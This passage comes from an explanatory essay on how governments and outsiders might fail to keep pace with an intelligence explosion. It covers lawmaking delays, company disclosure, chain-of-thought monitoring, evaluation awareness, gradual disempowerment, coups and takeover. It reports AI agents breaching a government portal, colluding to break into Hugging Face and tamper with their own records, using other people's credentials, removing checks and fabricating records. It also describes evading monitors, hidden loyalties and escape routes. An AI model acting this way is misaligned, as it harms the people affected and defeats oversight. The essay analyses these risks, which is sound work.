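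So far attackers have exploited only a small share of known software flaws. *Clubic* reported in November 2026 that more than 100,000 flaws had come to light that year, over twice the total for 2025, and that the share exploited had stayed near 1.4%. That still means the number of exploited flaws roughly doubled.

### How long a law takes

Passing a law takes longer than patching software. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Legislators were still negotiating it when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were due to start later. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, would have had to comply from August 2026. Makers of products that contain high-risk AI, such as medical devices, had until August 2027.

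Companies were still waiting for the technical standards they needed to comply. In July 2026, days before the first deadline, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. METR estimates that the length of the tasks AI can do doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would grow about 22-fold during the 16-month postponement of the first deadline.

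The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, little more than four months after the amendment became law. A ban on one narrow kind of product doesn't need years of work on standards. The slower rules also have some merit, because companies get time to prepare and legislators hear from the people a law will affect. A law written in general terms may still fit systems that nobody imagined when legislators drafted it. But they can't learn from how its duties work in practice until those duties start.

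Sandberg warns that more and more situations could fall into what he calls a policy vacuum, where someone must act but no policy exists. MacAskill expects governments to be slower than private companies even at adopting AI advice, because of privacy and procurement rules and doubts about its legitimacy.

### Acting quickly in an emergency

Governments can also move quickly. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, American aviation officials ordered all civilian aircraft in US airspace to land. About 4,500 landed within roughly three hours. In September 2008 the US Treasury asked Congress for $700 billion to rescue the banking system, and the President signed the law 13 days later. Scientists published the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December, whereas most earlier vaccines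 had taken many years.

These responses relied on earlier work. Aviation officials already had legal authority over the airspace, and controllers and pilots knew how to land planes. Vaccine researchers had studied related viruses and the underlying technology for years. They also overlapped stages of testing that normally follow one another, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. In terms of Amdahl's law, these changes shortened the chain of steps that had to happen in order.

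Congress acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis partly because the danger was easy to see. When the House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue, share prices plunged that day, and the House passed a revised version four days later. Congress also saved time by leaving most of the decisions to the Treasury, which soon bought shares in banks instead of the bad loans and securities it had asked for money to buy. Delegating this way is fast because fewer people have to agree, but it excludes people who would otherwise have had a say.

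Some of this would carry over to an intelligence explosion. Governments could pass emergency powers in advance, rehearse responses and agree on automatic limits like the trading pauses. The danger would be harder to see, because the early signs might be data inside a company. There would also be little prior research on a technology that was new that month.

The same people would also have to handle emergencies more often. Suppose a government faces an emergency every five years, and each takes up most of its leaders' attention for six months. That leaves four and a half years to recover, investigate what went wrong and write better rules. If emergencies came ten times as often and still took six months each, the next would begin as the last one ended.

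## Could outsiders find out and understand what was happening?

If the early signs of an intelligence explosion were data inside a few companies, outsiders would depend on someone telling them. They would then need time to read the information and enough expertise to understand it.

### What leaves the companies

AI companies use their strongest systems on their own work before selling them. Chan and colleagues think a company could automate much of its research this way without outsiders noticing. They cite the reporting rules of 2025, including California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. These rules either poorly cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which figures companies must report.

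To estimate r, the returns to research effort, an outsider would need to know how a company divides its research budget among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI researchers. To notice that an explosion had begun, officials would need regular figures on how much of the research AI was doing and how quickly the software was becoming more efficient. Some companies publish such figures voluntarily, as Anthropic did with the share of its code that AI writes. But each company chooses its own measures and can stop publishing any that embarrass it or help its rivals.

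Unreleased models also make progress look slower from outside. The Indian Express reports that the productivity gains METR described at Anthropic came from models the company hadn't released, the latest of which finished training between July and October 2026. According to thezvi, including the newest internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so the older figure was close.

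The error would grow if progress sped up. Suppose companies always release a model three months after they start using it. If AI improved ten times as fast as it does today, that delay would put the public behind by two and a half years of progress at today's rate.

### Evidence that only METR saw

Few outsiders have seen the automation of AI research as closely as the METR staff who assessed Anthropic's progress. Anthropic showed them unreleased models' test scores, internal surveys, and records of its spending on AI agents and how efficient its training had become. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, but not about the most sensitive topics. In return for this access, METR let Anthropic remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR could disclose only that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

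The full report was about 100 pages long, perhaps 40,000 words, which a person could read in under three hours. Outsiders had time to read the evidence in this case, but Anthropic removed most of it and let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some of the removed material hard to describe without revealing it. In a post that ETV Bharat reproduced, METR wrote that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

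Anthropic's argument that the details would help rivals go faster is hard to dismiss, and METR itself worries about faster development. An intelligence explosion would worsen the conflict between informing outsiders and not helping rivals, because methods for speeding up research would be more valuable to those rivals. A partial solution is to show the evidence to a few people who must keep it secret, and thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the whole report. But METR got access by invitation and to only one company, and another company could decide not to invite anyone.

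The public version of the risk report that Anthropic published in August was vaguer than the private version, which METR also read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speedup exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public description is accurate for that number, but most readers would picture a smaller one.

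METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but judges that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, so if it is right, outsiders found out nearly four months late. Five days later, in the investor documents for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

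### Months before anyone heard

Outsiders also learned late about AI agents that misused government websites. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam and did little harm, but Fortune reported that the police objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

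In October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic described unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Fortune counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had published by 16 October, most from May or June.

Three months is quick for an accident investigation, but at the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI can handle grew about 1.8-fold between June and September. By the time Australian officials heard what the agent had done, companies were probably using more capable agents.

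Part of the delay came before the companies knew what had happened. The Philadelphia police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, and a company running thousands of agents has to find the run that went wrong before it can tell anyone. A law that required a report within three days of discovery would shorten only the time after discovery. Agents could also make discovery harder. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work separately on a security test but cooperated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work.

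### Nineteen readers for one agent

If companies published everything their agents wrote, people would not have time to read it all. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), the psychologist Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, or 4,500 a minute. At that reading speed, about 19 people would have to read without a break to keep up with that one agent.

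| Agent's writing speed | Words a minute | Readers needed to keep up | Readers needed for a day's output, at eight hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens a second, typical of a flagship model | 2,700 | 11 | 34 |
| 100 tokens a second | 4,500 | 19 | 56 |
| 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast | 33,750 | 141 | 422 |

A thousand agents writing 100 tokens a second around the clock would keep about 56,000 people reading full time.

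Nobody would want to read everything the agents write, because agents repeat themselves and much of their output is code that a program can test. But 240 words a minute is a speed for ordinary prose, and people read contracts and proofs much more slowly.

Speed-reading courses wouldn't help much. Keith Rayner, Elizabeth Schotter and colleagues reviewed the research in *So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016) and found that people understand less when they read faster. They thought it unlikely that anyone could double or triple their speed and understand a text just as well.

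Changing the medium doesn't seem to help people take in information faster either. Christophe Coupé and colleagues found in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019) that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second in all 17 languages they studied. Speakers of some languages produce more syllables a second, but each syllable carries less information. In *The unbearable slowness of being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at only about 10 bits a second, in activities from typing to video games, although their senses take in perhaps a billion. The two estimates differ because they count information in different ways. If the limit lies in the brain, as Zheng and Meister argue, better screens or headsets wouldn't raise it.

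Many readers could divide the text among themselves, but each would know only a part, and they would have to spend time telling one another what they had found.

They could also read a sample. Suppose an agency picks 1,000 agent records at random out of a million. If one record in 1,000 shows misconduct, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

If ten records in a million show misconduct, an agency that reads 1,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. Random samples are good for learning what AI agents usually do, but bad for finding a rare disaster. The agency could do better by using software to pick out suspicious records, provided the software could recognize signs of misconduct.

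### Proofs that nobody has to understand

Mathematics in 2026 is a useful test of understanding, because the proofs were public and computers had already confirmed that they were right. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. People who trust the checker and agree that the formal statement matches the theorem can then rely on the result without reading the proof or understanding why the theorem is true.

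Before AI, checking a proof could take many years. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales used long computer calculations in a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls. Twelve referees worked on the proof for about four years and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team finished a formal, computer-checked version in 2014.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take one agent about a century without pause.

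Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, whereas for mathematicians a solution is only a proxy for understanding. People can still use a theorem they don't understand. For example, an engineer may need to know whether an equation has a solution, but not why. But mathematicians also study a proof to find out which of its ideas will work elsewhere, and they can't learn that from a Lean certificate.

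People could still contribute to the problem. On 20 November, about ten weeks after OpenAI's result, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that the equations can blow up without any outside force. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026) that AI had contributed heavily to the proof.

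The two teams also disagree about the history of the first proof. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Any mathematician can rerun the check on the proof, but only OpenAI can look through its records to see where the idea came from.

OpenAI released another computer-checked proof on 26 October. It shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This solves half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, Dan Kagan-Kans reported in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

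A committee of five outside experts accepted the Yang–Mills proof in November, less than five weeks after its release. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), by Michael Douglas, David Gross and colleagues, also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The proof checker Lean can't judge whether credit is proper, because that takes knowledge of the literature. Few people have that knowledge, and acceptance by five of them doesn't mean that physicists in general understand the proof.

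Experts came to understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question about quantum computers that had been open since 2009. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved it in early November 2026 with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

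Lean certified that proof too. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers who had posed the conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* later that month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. This took them a few weeks at most, though people had failed to find a proof in 17 years. Following a proof is much easier than finding one, so people can fall far behind in making discoveries and still understand them for a while.

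Whether outsiders could keep up with new proofs depends on how often they arrive. A group of specialists that needs two weeks to understand a major proof would have time to spare if one arrived every month. If one arrived every three days, then after a year the group would have understood 26 and have about 96 waiting.

Theoretical computer scientists have begun to limit paper submissions. STOC, one of the field's main conferences, had 1,665 papers on its public submission list for 2027, while the previous two editions drew about 800. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may now submit at most five papers, and each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both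 use AI.

*How Will We Judge?* (Lance Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theorists wants hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. A conference can set a similar limit because it decides which papers to accept, but outsiders can't limit an AI company to the number of discoveries they can follow.

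### Reading a model's reasoning

People have to watch what an AI agent does because nobody can write down in full what it should and shouldn't do. To trust a theorem, by contrast, they only have to agree on its statement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

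Some of the best evidence has come from the chain of thought, the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem. Models have had to write down the intermediate steps of hard problems, and these steps sometimes show that a model plans to cheat. Developers therefore often have another AI model read an agent's chain of thought along with its actions, so that they can stop the agent before it does harm.

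Monitoring a model through its written reasoning fails if the model no longer needs to write the steps down, or if it can control what the text looks like. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and 14 co-authors measured how much models can do without writing anything and how far they can control what they write. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent, though they call their measurements imperfect proxies for monitorability.

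Models that predict text better, or that have certain changes to their architecture, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, can give it more control over what it writes, and so can training on other models' output. These are all common ways to improve models, and OpenAI's models have been getting better at predicting text much faster since early 2026. The progress that would drive an intelligence explosion could therefore also make the systems' reasoning harder to follow.

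OpenAI had already seen the change in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) quotes the company as reporting "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, and a large increase in the tasks Astra can complete without any written reasoning. Journalists have reported that Astra's design lets it repeat parts of its internal computation before writing, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, but it still judged the written reasoning legible and informative, and saw no sign that the model was disguising it of its own accord.

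AISI had expected something like this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 interviews with experts in AI companies, government, charities and universities, and warned that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless someone intervened. The institute then tracked the properties that oversight depends on while testing leading models before release. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This evidence is better than a forecast because it comes from tests of actual models by a body that doesn't sell them.

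Monitors might still work on models that reason without words, at least for some tasks. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint, using models that reason in strings of numbers instead of text. The researchers translated the numbers into words and trained a monitor on the translation. In mathematics, this worked as well as reading ordinary written reasoning, and it mostly kept working on unfamiliar problems. A model that uses a hint in mathematics often leaves a visible mismatch between its steps and its answer. The method still did worse on question answering, which is closer to most of what outsiders want to know about an AI system, such as whether its advice to a minister is honest.

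Outsiders also see less of the models' reasoning than companies do. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that OpenAI gives outside users only summaries of the reasoning from several of its models, for safety reasons. Google displays the full reasoning in one of its products but not to programs that use its models directly, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns it. An independent researcher comparing models by their reasoning would have different kinds of evidence for each.

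### Whether summaries and reliable checks would be enough

People rely every day on things they don't understand. Airline passengers can't inspect a jet engine, and most wouldn't learn anything from its maintenance records. They trust the inspectors, with good reason, because crashes are very rare. Perhaps outsiders could live through an intelligence explosion in the same way, relying on honest summaries and dependable tests instead of their own understanding.

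The mathematics of 2026 partly supports this. Lean, a program that checks proofs, let people rely on a private company's proofs within days without trusting the company. But tests of AI systems lack some of Lean's advantages. Anyone can read the statement Lean checks and rerun the check, and a proof can't change because it is being checked, as an AI system's behavior might.

AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, on which OpenAI relies. It compared six models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The models wrote in their reasoning that someone was evaluating them in 57% to 84% of test cases, compared with 5% to 24% of cases in real use.

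Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied respected warnings less often in the test than in real cases, by 10 to 37 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual fear that models will behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Models succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed what the test was for, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test and real cases were only roughly matched, and six models is a small sample. Still, a regulator who relied on that test would have thought the models behaved worse than they did.

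OpenAI expects the problem to grow because each generation of models is better at spotting a test, so a simulation that fooled one generation may not fool the next. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether its goals are the intended ones. When a model nearly always suspects a test, testers have few chances to see how it behaves when it doesn't.

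Developers can monitor real use instead, where models suspect a test much less often. They can also have AI agents search for failures using a lot of computing power. OpenAI's searches of this kind found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were in their way and fabricated records without telling the user. These methods seem to find real problems, but they depend on access to the company's logs and models, so outsiders have to take the results on trust or ask for access like METR's.

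Someone has to decide what goes into a summary, and the August risk report shows that an accurate sentence can still give readers the wrong impression. An AI system could read every log and write the summary, but outsiders would then have to check that system too, and Chan and colleagues describe using AI reliably for oversight as an unsolved problem.

Outsiders could safely rely on summaries and checks for some subjects more than others. They could rely on the proof checker Lean for a theorem, and largely on automated tests for software with a clear purpose. For the pace of AI progress, they could rely on an outside evaluator like METR as long as companies kept giving it access. They would have the most difficulty judging whether an AI system was trustworthy, because the best evidence for that is deteriorating and most of it belongs to the company that built the system.

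Inspectors' own tests can also go wrong. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its security tests had gone beyond what their task allowed and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for at least a month. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes how it tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and then resumed most of its work.

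## How would people lose influence over events?

AISI could pause its security tests for a month because people still ran them and the delay was acceptable. People would lose influence over an intelligence explosion if such decisions became impossible or stopped making a difference. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who separates three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems could dominate people by using power against them, incapacitate them by making it harder for them to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Losing influence would not necessarily make people suffer, since a disenfranchised population could be rich and healthy.

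### Leaving out the slowest participant

An exchange can go no faster than its slowest participant. Sandberg points out that fast systems therefore have a reason to deal mainly with each other rather than with people. People in organisations already pass over colleagues who answer slowly, and engineers design programs to make few requests to slow components.

Suppose AI systems negotiate a contract for two companies over 20 rounds of offers. If each round takes a minute, they finish in 20 minutes. If one company wants a manager to approve every offer, and each approval takes four hours, the negotiation takes 80 working hours, or two weeks. A buyer in a hurry would choose a supplier that doesn't require a manager's approval. By Amdahl's law, the speedup from removing the manager grows as everything else gets faster.

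*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes what could happen to organisations that keep making this choice. Training works best on goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn to reduce reported crimes, or to raise profits on paper, more easily than it can learn to make people safer. Organisations that pursue the measurable goals look successful, so others copy them. People may notice that something is wrong, but the AI systems become better than people at winning the argument.

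Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, went further in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells stories of human extinction that no single person or AI system causes. In one, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions. Those that let the software decide outgrow those that keep human managers. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. The web gradually uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

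Christiano doubted this ending because a fully automated company could be just as efficient and still pay its profits to shareholders. He asked why it would use its resources against their interests. Competition may force a company to drop its managers without obviously forcing out its owners, so Critch's story seems to need a further failure, such as software whose real goals differ from what its buyers believe.

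Competition alone could also take a long time to displace companies that keep human approval. Suppose these companies make up 90% of an industry and grow 5% a year, while the others grow 25% a year. The companies with human approval would still have 61% of the industry after ten years and 22% after twenty. Companies can copy a successful rival much more quickly. In an intelligence explosion, the difference in growth could be far larger.

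Bringing people back after AI has replaced them would be hard. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that organisations which replace staff with AI save money immediately but lose the skills they need to govern their own systems. Cutting junior jobs may do the most lasting damage, because junior staff become the next experts.

A rule requiring every competitor, including foreign rivals, to keep a person in charge would remove the advantage of doing without one. People may also be able to give up one part of an activity and keep their role in the others, as they have in the stock market. Sandberg cites estimates that being a thousandth of a second faster is worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and no human trader can compete at that speed. But people still own the shares, and regulators still write the rules.

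### When companies and states no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps, even without a sudden jump in AI ability or any AI system seeking power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than the votes, though it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

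Companies need people as workers and as customers. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their wages and, without redistribution, most of their spending power. Companies would then have less reason to make what people want. People could start losing skills early, since firms and students have little reason to invest in abilities they expect AI to take over.

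States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by revenue from AI companies would lose less by ignoring its citizens, and one with automated police wouldn't risk officers refusing an order. Culture has also depended on people, so ideologies that badly harmed their followers tended to die out with them. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves could survive even if it badly harmed people.

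Each loss of influence makes the others more likely. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising to win laws that speed it up, as tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public attitudes. Some remedies could backfire. If a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would come to depend on the state at a time when it no longer needed them.

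Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people get richer, perhaps like Hanson's retired humans, but make a smaller share of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet even basic needs because machines outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

States that live on oil offer some evidence of what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government funded by AI with those of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and argues that governments should start taxing AI before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It claims that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Those two governments have spent heavily on citizens while allowing little political opposition, which is closer to relative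 disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, so a state's need for its citizens' taxes may matter more for winning political rights than for keeping them.

### What the labour share can't settle

If people were losing their economic role, the share of national income paid to workers should fall. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (International Business Times, December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Kulveit and colleagues cite a share of 60%, but their measure also counts the work of self-employed people, so the difference between the two figures isn't a ten-point drop.

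The decline has many possible causes. The employee share had been falling gradually since the 1970s, long before AI could do office work. It also falls when profits rise faster than pay, even if nobody loses a job.

A steady share wouldn't be very reassuring either. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, AI takes over the remaining tasks within a fixed time. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. An official who waited for wages to fall before acting might not act until most of the change was over.

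The labour share also measures income, so it is weak evidence of who makes decisions. Money that doesn't go to workers still mostly goes to human owners, who may or may not control what their companies do. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### Would the owners and leaders stay in charge?

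Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, accepts in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that human wages would end, but argues that the income would go to people who own shares in companies, and that AI systems could invest it well for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages of their own, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Davidson expects wealth to become very concentrated, but doesn't expect people as a whole to lose it.

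Davidson also doubts that the heads of a few governments and companies would let themselves be pushed aside if truthful AI advisers warned them, because there would be few of them and they'd have strong reasons to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power, even though AI does what people intend, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

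Kulveit replied that people can keep formal power while losing real control. Britain collects taxes in the King's name, but the King has very little say over the money. Similarly, an AI system that worked faithfully for a ministry might serve the institution rather than the minister. Kulveit also pointed out that property rights depend on the state to enforce them. This dependence matters more to people without wages.

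Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose power unnoticed. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later monarchs gave way partly because they knew this. That history looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in the rest, than a gradual loss of power.

Davidson then tried to make a stronger case for gradual disempowerment. In his version, about 20 AI companies and several blocs of countries compete. People prefer AI systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings. People who raise the alarm seem to be attacking everyone else's way of life, and governments can't verify each other's AI systems well enough to make a deal. He found this story more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely on that scale.

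The social scientist Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out the people who would organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict before the technology arrives, so events might branch or reverse.

Political movements are often slow, however. The campaign for American women's right to vote took 72 years from the Seneca Falls convention to the constitutional amendment. A movement that began only after AI had replaced most workers would also be unable to use strikes as leverage.

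### A few people with millions of AI workers

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. East Germany's secret police, for example, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants. That October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. The security forces held back during the march, but automated forces might not have.

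In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize power. Once AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, the plotters no longer need those people's consent. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone inside an AI company could train a hidden loyalty into its models, and those models could pass it on when they build their successors. A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, hack or design weapons.

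Chan and colleagues argue that courts, parliaments, companies and foreign states can restrain each other only while none of them can think and act far more effectively than the rest. An organisation with secret access to a far better AI system could, for instance, use it to tailor arguments to the few officials whose agreement it needed.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first to develop sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. Its supporters expect a small lead to grow once AI does the research. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be than that of a rival who stayed a fixed number of months behind.

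| The leader's software efficiency doubles every | Advantage from a two-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 1.4 times | 2.5 times |
| 2 months | 2 times | 8 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | 20 times | 8,000 times |

During an intelligence explosion, a lead that hardly matters today could become a huge advantage, even if it were no longer in time. To turn better software into military power, the leader would still need working drones, missile defences or cyberweapons, and physical weapons take time to build. Chan and colleagues add that technology tends to spread and that some advances help defenders more than attackers, but they also warn that a rival who feared falling behind might attack first. Amadori and colleagues note that a state that won the race might not remain stable.

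Developers could make a coup harder by training AI systems to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them, and by letting outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties. Governments could insist that several branches of the state have access to the strongest systems. Forethought wants data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. Agreements like these are much easier to reach before an intelligence explosion, when nobody knows who will be ahead, because afterwards the leader would have little reason to sign.

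### An AI takeover before people can respond

The people in charge might also lose control of the AI. *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* sets out the case in four steps:

1. It is practically possible to build AI able to disempower humanity by 2100.
2. If it is possible, incentives and failures to coordinate mean that someone will build it.
3. Giving AI its designers' goals is hard and many groups may try, so some powerful systems will have other goals.
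4. Taking power from people would help an AI achieve a large range of those goals.

If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Moderate doubts about several steps therefore make a large difference to the conclusion. The third step is especially open to dispute, because AI systems may help solve the problem of giving AI the right goals.

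Competition makes the second and third steps more likely. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build transformative AI and safety work slows them down, which gives each team a reason to skimp on safety. Knowing the other teams' progress can increase the danger.

How much warning people get depends on how fast the system improves. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The team shut it down after 28 minutes, or 14 doublings. They had that long only because about 0.6% of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to produce the same 1.0006 average, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and 14 doublings would have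 taken 1.4 seconds.

Yudkowsky compares AI to Fermi's uranium chain reaction to show how a tiny difference in feedback can separate a process that people can manage from one they can't. He doesn't claim that AI behaves like uranium. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to predict when the reaction would sustain itself, but nobody can make such a prediction for AI.

In Yudkowsky's slower scenario, AI gradually does more of the world's work until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year, which gives people some chance to react. In his faster scenario, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals computing power. It then orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build molecular factories. He says that whether this would be good or bad depends on the AI's goals.

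In 2026, Chan and colleagues described a less exotic way that people could begin to lose influence. AI systems that do most of the research could tamper with the training of their successors, so that the next generation shares the wrong goals. They could also escape from their developer's computers and form networks that people would struggle to shut down. Monitors might catch this early, but models are getting harder to monitor.

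People may get more warning than in Yudkowsky's faster scenario. Chan and colleagues think AI could far surpass people in narrow fields, such as mathematics and hacking, long before it did so in general. An AI that could break into computers but couldn't run a power station would still need people. But it would have good reason not to alarm them, so a quiet period wouldn't show that they were safe.

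### Decisions that nobody can undo

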